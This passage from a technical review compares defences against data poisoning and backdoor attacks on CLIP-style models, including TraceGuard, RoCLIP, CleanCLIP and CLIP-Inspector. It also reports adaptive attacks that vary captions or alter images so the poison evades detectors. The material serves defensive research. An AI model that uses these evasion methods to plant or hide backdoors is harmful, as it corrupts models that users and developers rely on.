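A patched banana with a caption about bananas should get normal support in both directions, because its neighbours are also pictures of bananas and captions about them. The main comparison covers 19 attacks but not this clean-label patch attack on CLIP. One of the 19 is CBV, a clean-label attack on models that write text, but CBV hardly worked even without a defence. TraceGuard's ability to detect the patched bananas is therefore unknown.

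### Deciding how much to remove

TraceGuard uses the six features to rank the dataset in five ways. The first ranking uses neighbour disagreement, and the second combines the two support features. The third uses either erasure gain or phrase frequency, whichever is more suspicious for a given pair, and the fourth does the same with erasure gain and the support gap. The fifth uses a pair's most suspicious value on any feature. Li and colleagues avoid averaging all six features because one strong signal could disappear among five normal ones.

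The filter then counts how many of the five rankings place each pair in their top 10%. The rankings behind this agreement count, *a<sub>i</sub>*, are not independent, because an extreme erasure gain alone can place a pair near the top of three of them.

The filter next picks the ranking whose top pairs have the most support from the others, and decides how far down to cut. For a cut that takes the top fraction *p*, the contrast *c*(*p*) is the mean agreement count above the cut minus the mean below it. Among fixed candidates between 1% and 70%, the filter chooses

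$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p:\,c(p)\geq 1}\;p\,\bigl(c(p)-2\bigr)$$

In an invented example, the mean agreement count is 4.0 in the top 2% of the ranking, 3.5 in the top 5% and 2.8 in the top 10%. Each ranking places a tenth of the data in its top 10%, so the mean over the whole dataset is 0.5. The contrasts are then about 3.57, 3.16 and 2.56, which give scores of 0.031, 0.058 and 0.056. The filter would select 5% because it has the highest score.

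This choice is provisional. TraceGuard looks for phrases that recur among the selected pairs but are rare in the full dataset, and builds an alternative set from all the pairs that contain them. It also looks for a sharp drop in a feature's values near the top of a ranking, and builds a smaller set from the pairs above the drop. It then removes the qualifying alternative with the highest contrast, or the provisional set if no alternative qualifies.

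Much of the filter's success comes from the revision. On MP-Nav, the provisional set contained 5% of the poisoned pairs and 20.1% of the clean ones, while the final set contained all the poisoned pairs and 4.4% of the clean ones. On Concept-Guided Backdoor, recall rose from 13.5% to 100%, and the false-positive rate fell from 15.1% to zero. This perfect separation suggests that the poisoned captions shared wording that no clean caption contained.

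### How well TraceGuard works

TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones across the 19 attack configurations. Its recall was at least 90% on every attack. After retraining, the attack metric was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17. Two of those 17, CorruptEncoder and CBV, were below 5% before filtering and rose slightly afterwards.

The two exceptions were ToxicTextCLIP and TokenSwap. The ToxicTextCLIP pairs that escaped were enough to keep the attack working, and TokenSwap still succeeded 39.2% of the time. However, TokenSwap succeeded only 6.27% of the time when Li and colleagues retrained the model in a separate control experiment, so the 39.2% may reflect an unlucky training run. Half of the TokenSwap dataset also appears to have been poisoned, a far higher share than a few hundred pairs hidden among millions.

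A comparison with equal amounts of removal gives better evidence, because each figure is a mean over three training runs:

| What they removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.37% | 67.19% | 88.67% |
| Random pairs, as many as TraceGuard removed | 28.36% | 57.51% | 88.80% |
| Pairs chosen by TraceGuard | 1.61% | 0.06% | 4.20% |
| All the poisoned pairs | 1.27% | 0.06% | 5.60% |

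On these attacks, TraceGuard did about as well as a defender who knew exactly which pairs were poisoned. The random removals show that shrinking the dataset alone would not have had this effect.

The effect on the model's normal performance varied. In the main comparison, performance fell by 18.8 points on Shadowcast and 14.2 on MP-Nav. The drop came mainly from removing poisoned examples rather than clean ones, apparently because the poisoned examples had helped the model with the ordinary task used to test it. When Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned examples that the filter had detected, performance fell to 69.67% on both attacks, slightly below the level after full filtering.

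Further experiments removed or simplified parts of TraceGuard. The table shows attack success after retraining, with one run per result:

| Version | Text-Guided Backdoor | Concept-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP++ | MP-Nav | PoisonedEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31.14% | 68.30% | 91.40% | 94.33% | 100% |
| Full TraceGuard | 0.91% | 0% | 3.20% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Average of the six rankings | 23.89% | 40.36% | 90.00% | 80.50% | 100% |
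| Fixed removal of 5% | 58.86% | 68.51% | 84.60% | 74.33% | 100% |
| No support features | 34.27% | 72.55% | 88.80% | 95.00% | 100% |
| No disagreement or support gap | 79.60% | 49.22% | 88.20% | 93.33% | 100% |
| No phrase features | 49.63% | 66.68% | 89.20% | 90.33% | 100% |
| No search for a sharp drop | 1.10% | 66.67% | 88.40% | 96.33% | 0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the features complement each other. The filter is also fragile, since leaving out any group of features made it nearly useless against most of these attacks.

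They also credit the flexible removal size, but the evidence for this is weaker. On BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, TraceGuard removed 5% of the data, the same share as the fixed rule that failed, so its advantage there came from choosing different pairs.

### Small amounts of poison and other encoders

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against BadCLIP++ at four nonzero poisoning rates below 5%. It discarded 10% of the data each time but missed every poisoned pair. In the main comparison, however, it caught every BadCLIP++ pair when they made up only about 0.3% of the data. The preprint does not explain the difference.

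Dataset size may be the reason. The main comparison had 100,000 pairs, and the catch rates suggest that 300 were poisoned. If the test of different poisoning rates reused those 300 pairs, it could reach a 20% rate only in a dataset of 1,500 pairs or fewer. At that rate, TraceGuard caught all the poison and removed 20.07% of the data, which fits removing 301 of 1,500 pairs. In a dataset that small, a 1% rate means 15 poisoned pairs, which may be too few to form a recognisable pattern.

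If this explanation is right, the filter's success depends partly on the number of poisoned pairs, as the attack's does, so a low poisoning rate may matter less in a large dataset. But backdoors can work at rates far below 0.3%.

More poison did not always make detection easier. On Concept-Guided Backdoor, recall fell from 100% to 3.38% when the poisoned share of the data rose from 10% to 20%. When TokenSwap poisoned a quarter of the data, the filter caught every poisoned example but also discarded a third of the clean ones.

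The choice of reference encoder matters even more. Li and colleagues repeated the detection test on all 19 datasets with four other encoders, keeping the settings the same. The averages for those four are calculated from their results for each attack.

| Reference encoder | Mean poison recall | Mean false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% | 6.4% |
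| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67% | 5.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% | 12.7% |
| SigLIP Base | 28% | 9.1% |

The headline recall therefore applies to TraceGuard with its default encoder. Thresholds that suit that encoder may not suit the others, and a defender who does not know the attack cannot tell in advance which encoder will reveal it. Even so, TraceGuard's mean recall with three of the alternative encoders was 63% to 72%, higher than VDC's 47% in the main comparison.

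Several attacks in one dataset can also defeat the filter because it selects only one set of suspicious pairs. In a dataset with equal numbers of pairs from the patch backdoor and BadCLIP++, it caught all of the BadCLIP++ pairs but only 4.67% of the patch pairs. When Li and colleagues added BadCLIP and ToxicTextCLIP, the filter caught less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ pairs but at least 90% of the pairs from each of the other attacks.

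The largest dataset in these tests had 591,753 examples. Computing embeddings and initial scores for it took 79 to 107 minutes, depending on the encoder, and selecting the pairs took about two more hours. The time for embeddings and scores grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so on the same hardware that step would take five to seven weeks for the 400 million pairs in CLIP's original training set.

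### Changing the pairings during training

RoCLIP does not try to find the poison. Instead, it prevents the model from training consistently on each image with its own caption.

RoCLIP keeps a pool of captions equal in size to 2% of the dataset and continually replaces the oldest ones. In every third epoch, it matches each image with the most similar caption in the pool. In the other epochs, the model trains on the original pairs. A clean picture of a cat usually gets another caption about cats from the pool. If the attacker has paired a picture of a dog with a caption about bananas, the picture is not yet close to banana captions early in training, so it usually gets a caption unrelated to the attack. RoCLIP also alters the data at random, for example by cropping and blurring images or replacing words with synonyms.

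*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* tests RoCLIP on a million pairs from CC3M. RoCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5% and that of a patch backdoor from 78% to zero. Classifiers trained on its embeddings were more accurate on nine of ten datasets, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.63%, a loss of almost a third. The paper nevertheless describes zero-shot performance as similar to CLIP's.

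In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, the random alterations alone provided much of the protection, reducing targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5% and the backdoor from 42.3% to 0.33%. Matching with the caption pool alone reduced the two attacks to 0% and 0.67% respectively, but it made the embeddings slightly less useful for classification.

RoCLIP, which changes the captions paired with images, reduced the success rate of a clean-label attack from 97.3% to zero. This is surprising because a patched image of a banana would get another caption about bananas, so the model could still learn to associate the patch with the word.

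Bansal and colleagues trained a model on poisoned data while also teaching it to match each image and each caption with a randomly altered copy of itself. The clean-label attack then succeeded 0.01% of the time, compared with 83.58% under ordinary training. Three backdoors with mismatched captions still succeeded more than 88% of the time. Ordinary-looking captions may therefore make an attack harder to detect but easier to disrupt with altered copies.

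### Repairing the trained model

CleanCLIP uses altered copies after training, when the backdoor is already in the model. The defender fine-tunes the model on image-text pairs known to be clean, and minimises

$$a\,L_{\text{pairs}}+b\,L_{\text{copies}}$$

The first term is the ordinary CLIP loss, which preserves the links between images and captions. The second has a similar form but matches each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself. The weights *a* and *b* set the balance between the two terms. Learning about images and text separately weakens associations that depend only on the two appearing together, such as the one between the patch and bananas.

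Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs cut the patch backdoor's success rate from 99.94% to 10.46%, and the clean-label version's from 83.58% to 11.08%. Zero-shot accuracy fell from roughly 19% by about one point or less. Both loss terms are necessary. With the CLIP loss alone, the patch backdoor still succeeded 99.8% of the time, while the other term alone reduced its success rate to 0.9% but also cut accuracy to 13.05%.

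CleanCLIP depends on having enough clean data. With 50,000 clean pairs, the patch backdoor still succeeded 50.32% of the time. When Bansal and colleagues used 250,000 pairs to repair a poisoned copy of OpenAI's much stronger CLIP model, the success rate fell from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

CleanCLIP was much less effective against BadCLIP, whose trigger resembles the target from the start. *CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang et al., 2024) attributes this to where the patched images lie in the embedding space. An ordinary trigger gathers them into a separate cluster, which CleanCLIP breaks up, but BadCLIP places them among real images of the target, so no such cluster forms.

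CleanerCLIP therefore adds two altered versions of some captions during fine-tuning. One shortens the caption but keeps the main objects and the relation between them. The other changes the meaning by replacing the nouns, adjectives or verb. From the invented caption "a brown dog chases a red ball", it might produce "dog chases ball" and "dog paints ball". Training moves the image's representation towards the accurate version and away from the false one, so that small differences in meaning matter more.

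In tests by Xun and colleagues, CleanerCLIP reduced BadCLIP's success rate from 99.27% to 17.85%, while CleanCLIP reduced it to 69.87%. CleanerCLIP also lowered accuracy on clean images from 58.77% to 51.29%, a slightly larger drop than with CleanCLIP.

This result came from favourable conditions. The defender had a clean copy of the 500,000 pairs that the attacker built the poisoned set from. Xun and colleagues also altered 3,000 captions per round for BadCLIP but only 1,000 for the other attacks, and a real defender would not know which attack to prepare for. They tested only triggers in images, and acknowledge that they don't know how well the method works against attacks through text.

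### What happened in a common test

Li and colleagues tested all these defences against the same attacks. Each cell shows the reduction in the attack metric, then the change in clean performance, both in percentage points. Dashes mark combinations they did not report. MM-Poison is the image-search attack of Yang, He and colleagues.

| Attack | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
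| Patch backdoor | 15.4 / −14.9 | 0 / 0 | 37.5 / −0.5 | 37.5 / +3.8 |
| Targeted poisoning | 0 / −13.0 | 0 / +0.5 | 0 / −1.6 | 100 / +1.1 |
| MM-Poison | 20.8 / −59.0 | 15.2 / −8.9 | 19.1 / −9.0 | 19.8 / −0.5 |
| BadCLIP | 0 / +25.5 | 10.3 / −12.1 | 1.2 / −8.9 | 69.7 / +0.3 |
| BadCLIP++ | 85.4 / −5.2 | 4.0 / −1.4 | 2.4 / −15.6 | 88.2 / −2.4 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 92.9 / −17.8 | 0.2 / +11.4 | −0.4 / +6.2 | −0.9 / −1.2 |
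| C² Attack | – | 91.8 / +3.5 | – | 92.9 / −4.6 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | – | 4.1 / +9.3 | −0.7 / +9.6 | 54.8 / +6.6 |

Each defence had its own undefended model, and the attack worked better on some of these models than on others. A reduction of zero can therefore mean that the attack failed even without the defence. RoCLIP's result for BadCLIP is probably an example. Clean performance rose by 25.5 points, so the undefended model must have been poor, and the attack may never have worked on it.

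CleanCLIP's zero-point drop on the patch backdoor also conflicts with the drop of almost 90 points that Bansal and colleagues measured. Clean performance did not change either, which suggests that the fine-tuning had little effect or that the attack had failed from the start.

CleanCLIP's weakness against BadCLIP is better established. CleanCLIP's reduction was 10.3 points here, 9.2 in tests by Liang, Zhu and colleagues, and 29.4 in tests by Xun and colleagues. The backdoor mostly survived in all three cases.

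The results for CleanerCLIP disagree much more. It reduced BadCLIP's success rate by 81.4 points in its designers' tests but by only 1.2 points here. Differences in the amount of clean data and the number of altered captions may explain some of the gap. Until someone repeats the test with matching settings, a defender should not rely on the larger figure. CleanerCLIP also did little against BadCLIP++, and Liang, Jing and colleagues had found the same with a stronger attacker.

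RoCLIP was the only one of the four defences to stop ToxicTextCLIP. This contradicts Yao and colleagues, who found that ToxicTextCLIP gets past RoCLIP. The attack pairs pictures with captions about something else, so RoCLIP should weaken it by matching those pictures with different captions. But RoCLIP also lowered clean performance by 17.8 points. On MM-Poison, it lowered clean performance by 59 points and weakened the attack by only one point more than TraceGuard did.

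Dilution could explain CleanCLIP's success against C² Attack. The trigger is a concept that also occurs in clean images, so fine-tuning on clean data can teach the concept's normal meaning again, whereas a patch trigger never appears in those images. CleanCLIP reduced Text-Guided Backdoor's success only slightly, which seems to count against this explanation because that attack's trigger is an ordinary word. However, the attack's success rate varies too much for one comparison to settle the matter, and ordinary training on clean data did weaken its basic version in tests by Zhang, Yu and colleagues.

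### A mistaken account of CleanCLIP

The original papers and the common test do not support the account of CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP in the review by Kuniyilh and Machacy. The review says CleanCLIP identifies poisoned associations during pretraining by filtering out pairs with suspicious similarity. It also concludes that triggers based on meaning can bypass CleanCLIP, and it rates CleanerCLIP as highly robust.

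In CleanCLIP, Bansal and colleagues fine-tune a trained model on separate clean data without identifying the poisoned pairs. When they used the same combination of losses during pretraining on poisoned data, the defence failed against three of four backdoors. For comparison, they also tested a version of Anti-Backdoor Learning, which searches for poisoned pairs during training. It found 64.66% of the poisoned pairs for the patch backdoor but only 3 of the 1,500 for the clean-label backdoor.

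A trigger based on meaning therefore cannot bypass CleanCLIP just by passing a similarity filter. CleanCLIP reduced the success rate of C² Attack, which uses such a trigger, by 91.8 percentage points. BadCLIP and BadCLIP++, the attacks that most clearly defeat CleanCLIP, use patches fitted to the target.

The claim that CleanerCLIP is robust rests on its designers' own tests. In the common test, it achieved reductions of 1.2 points on BadCLIP and 2.4 on BadCLIP++, which are hard to reconcile with that claim even allowing for differences in settings.

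### Models that write text

RoCLIP, CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP are designed for models that match images with text. For attacks on models that answer questions or write captions, Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with Robust Instruction Tuning, which restricts what the model can learn during fine-tuning.

| Attack | Robust Instruction Tuning | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 89.5 / −13.7 | 97.0 / −18.8 |
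| MP-Nav | 94.3 / −36.8 | 93.7 / −14.2 |
| BadSem | 62.8 / −0.7 | 74.0 / +0.1 |
| VL-Trojan | 96.6 / −92.4 | 96.1 / −1.2 |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 68.5 / −80.6 | 68.5 / +19.4 |

The cells again show the reduction in the attack metric and the change in clean performance. Robust Instruction Tuning almost eliminated VL-Trojan, but this has little value because the model also lost 92.4 points on its normal task and no longer works. On BadSem, the restriction lowered clean performance by less than a point but weakened the attack less than TraceGuard did.

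### Checking inputs when the model is in use

BDetCLIP tries to detect images that contain a trigger when a user submits them, by comparing the model's responses to contrasting text prompts. It doesn't change the training data or the model, so it could help a user who has downloaded a finished model without access to its training data.

In tests by Li and colleagues, BDetCLIP reduced the success rate of BadCLIP++ by 83.3 points, far more than either repair method did, and that of BadCLIP by 29.6 points. It had no effect on targeted poisoning, where the input contains no trigger, and almost none on C² Attack, where the trigger is an ordinary part of the picture. It also did not reduce the success rate of the patch backdoor, which has a visible trigger, possibly because the undefended model in that test had not learned the backdoor. Clean performance fell by 2.4 to 5.4 points across the five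 attacks. BDetCLIP leaves the false association in the model, so any image that the detector misses can still activate it.

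## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

TraceGuard achieved its high average recall against attacks whose designers had never seen the filter. An attacker who knows how a filter scores pairs can keep changing the poisoned pairs until they pass. Li and colleagues, who describe this as an arms race in which attackers fit their poison to each new detection rule, also tested TraceGuard against attackers who know how it works.

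### Why plausibility is a weak test

Stealthy attacks pass a filter partly by chance, because they were designed for a different goal. For example, Shadowcast and ToxicTextCLIP were both designed to make poison look natural to people, but the CLIP-score filter missed every Shadowcast pair and caught most of the ToxicTextCLIP pairs. Such results depend on the threshold, the encoder and the property the filter measures, so a defender may be able to reverse them by changing a setting.

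An attacker who designs poison against the filter's own score can redesign it after the defender moves the threshold. Poison that passes the filter this way is therefore better evidence that the method itself is weak than poison that passes without being designed against the score. Catching stealthy attacks is limited evidence that a filter is secure, since it may still fail against an attacker who has read its description.

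Recall alone can't show whether an adaptive attack has worked. An attacker could reduce recall to zero by making every poisoned pair harmless. A fair test therefore needs three success rates: *A*<sub>0</sub> for the original attack without a defence, *A*<sub>1</sub> for the adapted attack without a defence, and *A*<sub>2</sub> for the adapted attack after the defence. Two differences then separate the effect of the adaptation from the effect of the defence:

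$$\text{cost to the attacker}=A_0-A_1,\qquad \text{protection from the defence}=A_1-A_2$$

If recall is low and *A*<sub>2</sub> is high, the filter has failed. If *A*<sub>1</sub> is already near zero, the attacker has ruined the attack, so a low *A*<sub>2</sub> doesn't show that the filter works. Evaluators should also report the false-positive rate and repeat the training several times, because success rates can vary widely between runs.

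One successful adaptive attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, but a defence that withstands one attempt might still fail against a more skilled attacker.

### Hiding poison among clean embeddings

Researchers first encountered this problem in image classifiers. Some detectors for these models look for groups of poisoned examples in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while producing an answer. According to Li and colleagues, Tan and Shokri (2020) and Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can make the representations of poisoned examples resemble those of clean ones while the attack still works. This leaves little difference between the two groups for a detector to measure.

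The density detector for CLIP relies on a similar gap. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang and colleagues tested it against an attacker who controls training and penalises the model whenever a patched image gets a high outlier score. The penalty lowered the model's clean accuracy from 17% to 15.94% but did not hide the poison, as the AUC of the SLOF measure rose from 99.86% to 100%.

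Huang and colleagues explain that an image's outlier score depends on the other examples in a random batch, so a change that makes the image look normal in one batch may not work in another. They argue that an attacker cannot account for every combination in a dataset of millions. This argument is not conclusive, because ordinary clean images get low scores in most batches without anyone arranging their neighbours. An attacker might only need to move the patched images into a dense region of clean ones, as BadCLIP++ tries to do.

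The rise in AUC also suggests that the adaptation was poor, since it was meant to make the scores less suspicious. The test used a single patch trigger, and Huang and colleagues call its set-up unrealistic for data poisoning. An attacker who only plants pairs cannot add a penalty to the training, because the defender trains the model that supplies the embeddings. Such an attacker has to hide the poison through the choice of images and captions, which the test did not cover.

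### Three attacks adapted to TraceGuard

Li and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard and adapted BadCLIP++, MP-Nav and Text-Guided Backdoor to it. They altered the poisoned images so that each pair's image neighbours and text neighbours agreed better, varied the wording that the poisoned texts share, using two, four or eight alternatives, or did both. This gave seven adapted versions of each attack. They kept the clean data and the share of poison the same. The table shows a selection of the results, with success rates averaged over three training runs.

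| Version of the attack | Poison recall | Success without a filter | Success after TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BadCLIP++**, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| Altered images | 99.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| Four wordings | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| Altered images and four wordings | 1.0% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| **MP-Nav**, original | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| Altered images | 75% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Four wordings | 100% | 95.4% | 0.7% |
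| Altered images and four wordings | 80% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| **Text-Guided Backdoor**, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Altered images | 16.9% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |
| Four wordings | 23.8% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Eight wordings | 29.3% | 11.5% | 28.8% |

Varying the wording did not weaken BadCLIP++ or MP-Nav, but TraceGuard still caught every poisoned pair. This fits the idea that poisoned pairs can share an attack pattern even when their wording differs. The model learned the same false association from all the wordings, and the pairs kept enough in common for TraceGuard to find them. TraceGuard can also combine several rare phrases when no single phrase covers enough of the suspicious pairs, which may be why even eight wordings did not evade it.

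Altering the images made both attacks fail. BadCLIP++'s success rate of 8.8% is effectively a complete failure, because the measured rate was still 9% after TraceGuard had removed every poisoned pair from the version with four wordings.

When Li and colleagues changed both the images and the wording in BadCLIP++, the filter caught only 1% of the poisoned pairs. But the changes also lowered the attack's success rate by 79 points, so the poison no longer worked. The filter provided no protection, since the success rate was about two points higher after filtering. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that hiding the measured relationships weakens an attack, but they add that it does not prove that every successful evasion must do so.

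Even that cautious reading may be too generous to the defence. Altering the images alone ruined BadCLIP++, even though the filter still caught 99.7% of its pairs. The pairs became hard to find only after the attacker added four wordings, and varied wording alone does not weaken this attack. The attack may therefore have failed because of this particular way of altering images, rather than because its pairs were harder to detect.

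One possible explanation is that the altered images gave the victim model another way to match the captions. Li and colleagues kept the images close to the target text in the reference encoder. If they were also close in the victim model, it could match each pair without the trigger and would learn less about the trigger. The alterations may also have damaged BadCLIP++'s fitted trigger.

The filter failed most clearly against Text-Guided Backdoor. With two wordings, recall fell from 100% to 12.7%, while the false-positive rate rose from 5.3% to 9.9%. TraceGuard therefore removed poisoned and clean examples at almost the same rate, and the poisoned share of the data fell by only about 3%. After filtering, the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time, about ten times as often as the original attack. All seven adapted versions had average success rates between 11.9% and 30.3% after filtering.

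It is less clear whether evading detection made the attack less successful. Li and colleagues conclude that it did not, because without a filter, the version with two wordings succeeded more often than the original. But the other six versions succeeded less often than the original, with average success rates between 11.5% and 19.1%. The standard deviations across the three runs ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 points, so the results are consistent with either a moderate reduction in success or none.

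Recall rose from 12.7% with two wordings to 29.3% with eight, so more variety did not make the poison harder to find. For each number of wordings, recall and the false-positive rate were the same with and without altered images. Detection here seems to depend on the wording, which fits the earlier finding that phrase frequency best exposed this attack.

The altered images targeted the same encoder that TraceGuard uses by default, and the tests with other encoders covered only the original attacks. A defender could try to surprise the attacker by switching encoders, but TraceGuard works much less well with the alternatives.

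### An attack adapted to a model inspector

A defender can also look for a backdoor in the finished model. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) consider a company that pays a provider to adapt CLIP to its task by prompt tuning. Prompt tuning here leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small network that supplies part of the text input for each image. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that network, so the company has the model inspected before using it.

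The inspector uses 1,000 unlabelled images that have nothing to do with the task. For each class, it searches for a faint pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class when added to the picture. If the class is the target of a backdoor, the search should be unusually easy and the pattern should work on most images. The inspector combines these two signs in a score for each class *c*:

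$$S(c)=\frac{a(c)-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}-\frac{\ell(c)-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here *a*(*c*) is the share of images that the pattern makes the model classify as *c*, and *ℓ*(*c*) is the average loss during the search, which is low if the search is easy. Each *μ* is a mean and each *σ* a standard deviation over all the classes examined. The inspector flags the model if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the mean score. In tests on 10 clean and 40 backdoored models, it classified 47 of the 50 correctly.

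Jindal and colleagues then adapted the prompt-tuning version of BadCLIP, one of the attacks. They trained the model to respond to the exact trigger and ignore close copies, because the inspector can only reconstruct an approximation of it. The attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 64.1% on classes seen in training and from 96.7% to 48% on other classes.

The adaptation had little effect on detection. The inspector flagged nine of ten models with the original attack, and in the *CLIP-Inspector* supplement, Jindal and colleagues count eight of ten with the adapted one. One of the two misses was on a dataset of satellite images, where the inspector had also missed the original attack. They count the other, on a dataset of human actions, as a miss because the reconstructed trigger worked on fewer than half of the images. By the same rule, a model trained on textures would also be a miss,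 since its reconstructed trigger worked on 31.5% of the images, and the count would fall to seven.

The reconstructed trigger can also help repair a model. Jindal and colleagues added it to correctly labelled images and fine-tuned the adapted models on these images, which reduced the attack's average success rate from about 64% to 4.2%. Fine-tuning on clean images alone reduced it only to 59.4%.

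One adaptation is not enough evidence for the supplement's conclusion that any adaptation that reduces detection would "inevitably harm the attacker's objective". The one tested was also not very effective, since the reconstructed triggers it was meant to defeat still worked on an average of 69.8% of the inspector's images. The harm to the attack varied widely between datasets. On classes seen in training, the adapted attack still succeeded 93% of the time for photographs of aircraft but only 37.3% of the time for pets.

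These results concern a provider who controls the training, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker could do by planting pairs. They also do not cover triggers based on meaning. Jindal and colleagues write that nobody had yet demonstrated such attacks on CLIP, but C² Attack (2025) uses a concept as its trigger. An inspector that searches for faint patterns might miss such a trigger.

### Triggers that survive cleaning

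CleanCLIP and RoCLIP both use randomly altered images to weaken the link between a trigger and its target. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, suspected that this defence works only if the alterations resemble the trigger. They replaced the usual random-noise trigger with regular shapes, such as stripes, or with a text watermark. Their attacker can plant poisoned data but has no control over training.

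The table shows attack success before and after cleaning. Singh, Croce and Hein used both methods to fine-tune a poisoned model, although RoCLIP's designers intended it for training from scratch.

| Trigger | Before cleaning | After CleanCLIP | After RoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2% | 14.2% | 75.1% |
| Patch of stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% | 82.0% |
| Noise over the whole image | 99.4% | 19.5% | 1.5% |
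| Text watermark | 95.6% | 42.4% | 59.1% |

Switching to the new triggers barely reduced the attack's success before cleaning. The striped patch worked as well as the noise patch, and the watermark's success rate was less than four points lower than that of noise over the whole image. After cleaning with CleanCLIP, the striped patch succeeded more than four times as often as the noise patch.

Two further experiments support the explanation. Giving more weight to the altered copies in CleanCLIP did not remove the striped patch, even when the weight was enough to reduce the model's clean accuracy. Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations let it remove a striped pattern laid over the whole image, but not the watermark. A defender would need to guess the trigger in advance, which is rarely possible.

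These triggers are a weak test of similarity-based detection. Watermarks are common on web images, but they have no natural connection to the target, and the attacker still replaces each caption with one about the target. A CLIP-score filter could look for the same mismatch between image and caption as in the plain patch attack. Singh and colleagues show only that an attacker can easily evade a defence that relies on a property the attack does not need, such as the trigger's appearance.

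They also propose a repair method, PAR, which pushes the repaired model's embeddings away from the poisoned model's while the ordinary CLIP loss preserves normal performance. PAR reduced the watermark's success rate to 18.1%. However, PAR does not rely on strong alterations, so triggers designed to survive them do not test how PAR holds up against an adaptive attack.

### Does evasion make the attack weaker?

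TraceGuard's design assumes that an attack cannot work without the shared influence behind the relationships it measures. If that is right, hiding those relationships should often weaken the attack. The 21 adapted versions tested against TraceGuard give mixed support:

| Result | Number of versions | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| The attack stayed strong and the filter caught all the poison | 6 | BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav with varied wording |
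| The attack collapsed and the filter still caught at least 75% | 6 | MP-Nav with altered images, and BadCLIP++ with altered images and at most two wordings |
| The attack collapsed and the filter missed 99% | 2 | BadCLIP++ with altered images and four or eight wordings |
| The filter missed more than 70%, with an uncertain cost to the attacker | 7 | All versions of Text-Guided Backdoor |

Only the two versions in the third row were both successfully concealed and clearly weaker, and both come from the same attack. The six in the second row lost their strength, but most of their poison was still detectable. The attack adapted to CLIP-Inspector showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. These results show that a clumsy adaptation can weaken an attack, but not that concealment necessarily does.

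Text-Guided Backdoor shows why the assumption may fail in practice. An attack has to influence the victim model, but TraceGuard measures repeated phrases and neighbours in a reference encoder. For this attack, those measurements are only weakly related to influence on the victim model, so an attacker may be able to change them without changing what the model learns.

It also matters who designed the attacks. The teams led by Li, Huang and Jindal each designed the adaptive attacks on their own defence, and only Li and colleagues report a clear failure. Singh and colleagues, who were proposing a replacement for two defences built by others, found an easy way past both. TraceGuard was tested against three attacks, and the density detector and CLIP-Inspector against one each, so a determined outsider could well find an adaptation that the designers missed.

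## Can a detector tell an attack from an accidental correlation?

In the tests described so far, researchers planted the poison themselves, so they knew which pairs belonged to an attack. A model trained on web data can also learn harmful associations that nobody intended. If a detector also flags the pairs behind those associations, the defender has to decide whether a flag indicates an attack and whether to delete the data.

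### The birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues describe a likely accidental correlation in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They trained a CLIP model on CC3M without adding any poison, ranked the images by their local-density scores and checked the most unusual ones by hand. Among these were many similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." There is no evidence that anyone planted the pictures, which appear 798 times. That is about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the share their patch backdoor needed.

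The caption describes the picture, so a CLIP-score filter is unlikely to reject these pairs. But repetition may train the model to react so strongly to the cake that it ignores everything else in an image.

To test this, Huang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse, a method for reconstructing a trigger from a trained model. It searches for a pattern that moves many different images close to a chosen caption while covering as little of each image as possible. The recovered cake pattern succeeded on 92.38% of the ImageNet test images they added it to. They repeated the search on a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, which had a ResNet-50 image encoder and was trained on CC12M. There, the pattern succeeded 98.92% of the time.

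Such a search might find a powerful pattern for any caption, even in a model without a backdoor. As a control, the team ran it twice with a caption about a great white shark, and the resulting patterns succeeded only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. But the shark searches started from random values, while the cake search started from a picture of a cake. This gave the cake search an advantage, because any working CLIP model should match a picture of a cake with a caption about a cake. A fairer control would have started from a picture of a shark.

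The experiment shows that an attacker could exploit the cake pattern in both models. It is weaker evidence that the 798 copies caused the problem, especially in the OpenCLIP model, because Huang and colleagues counted the copies in CC3M but not in CC12M. Retraining a model without the copies and repeating the search would test this more directly.

### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

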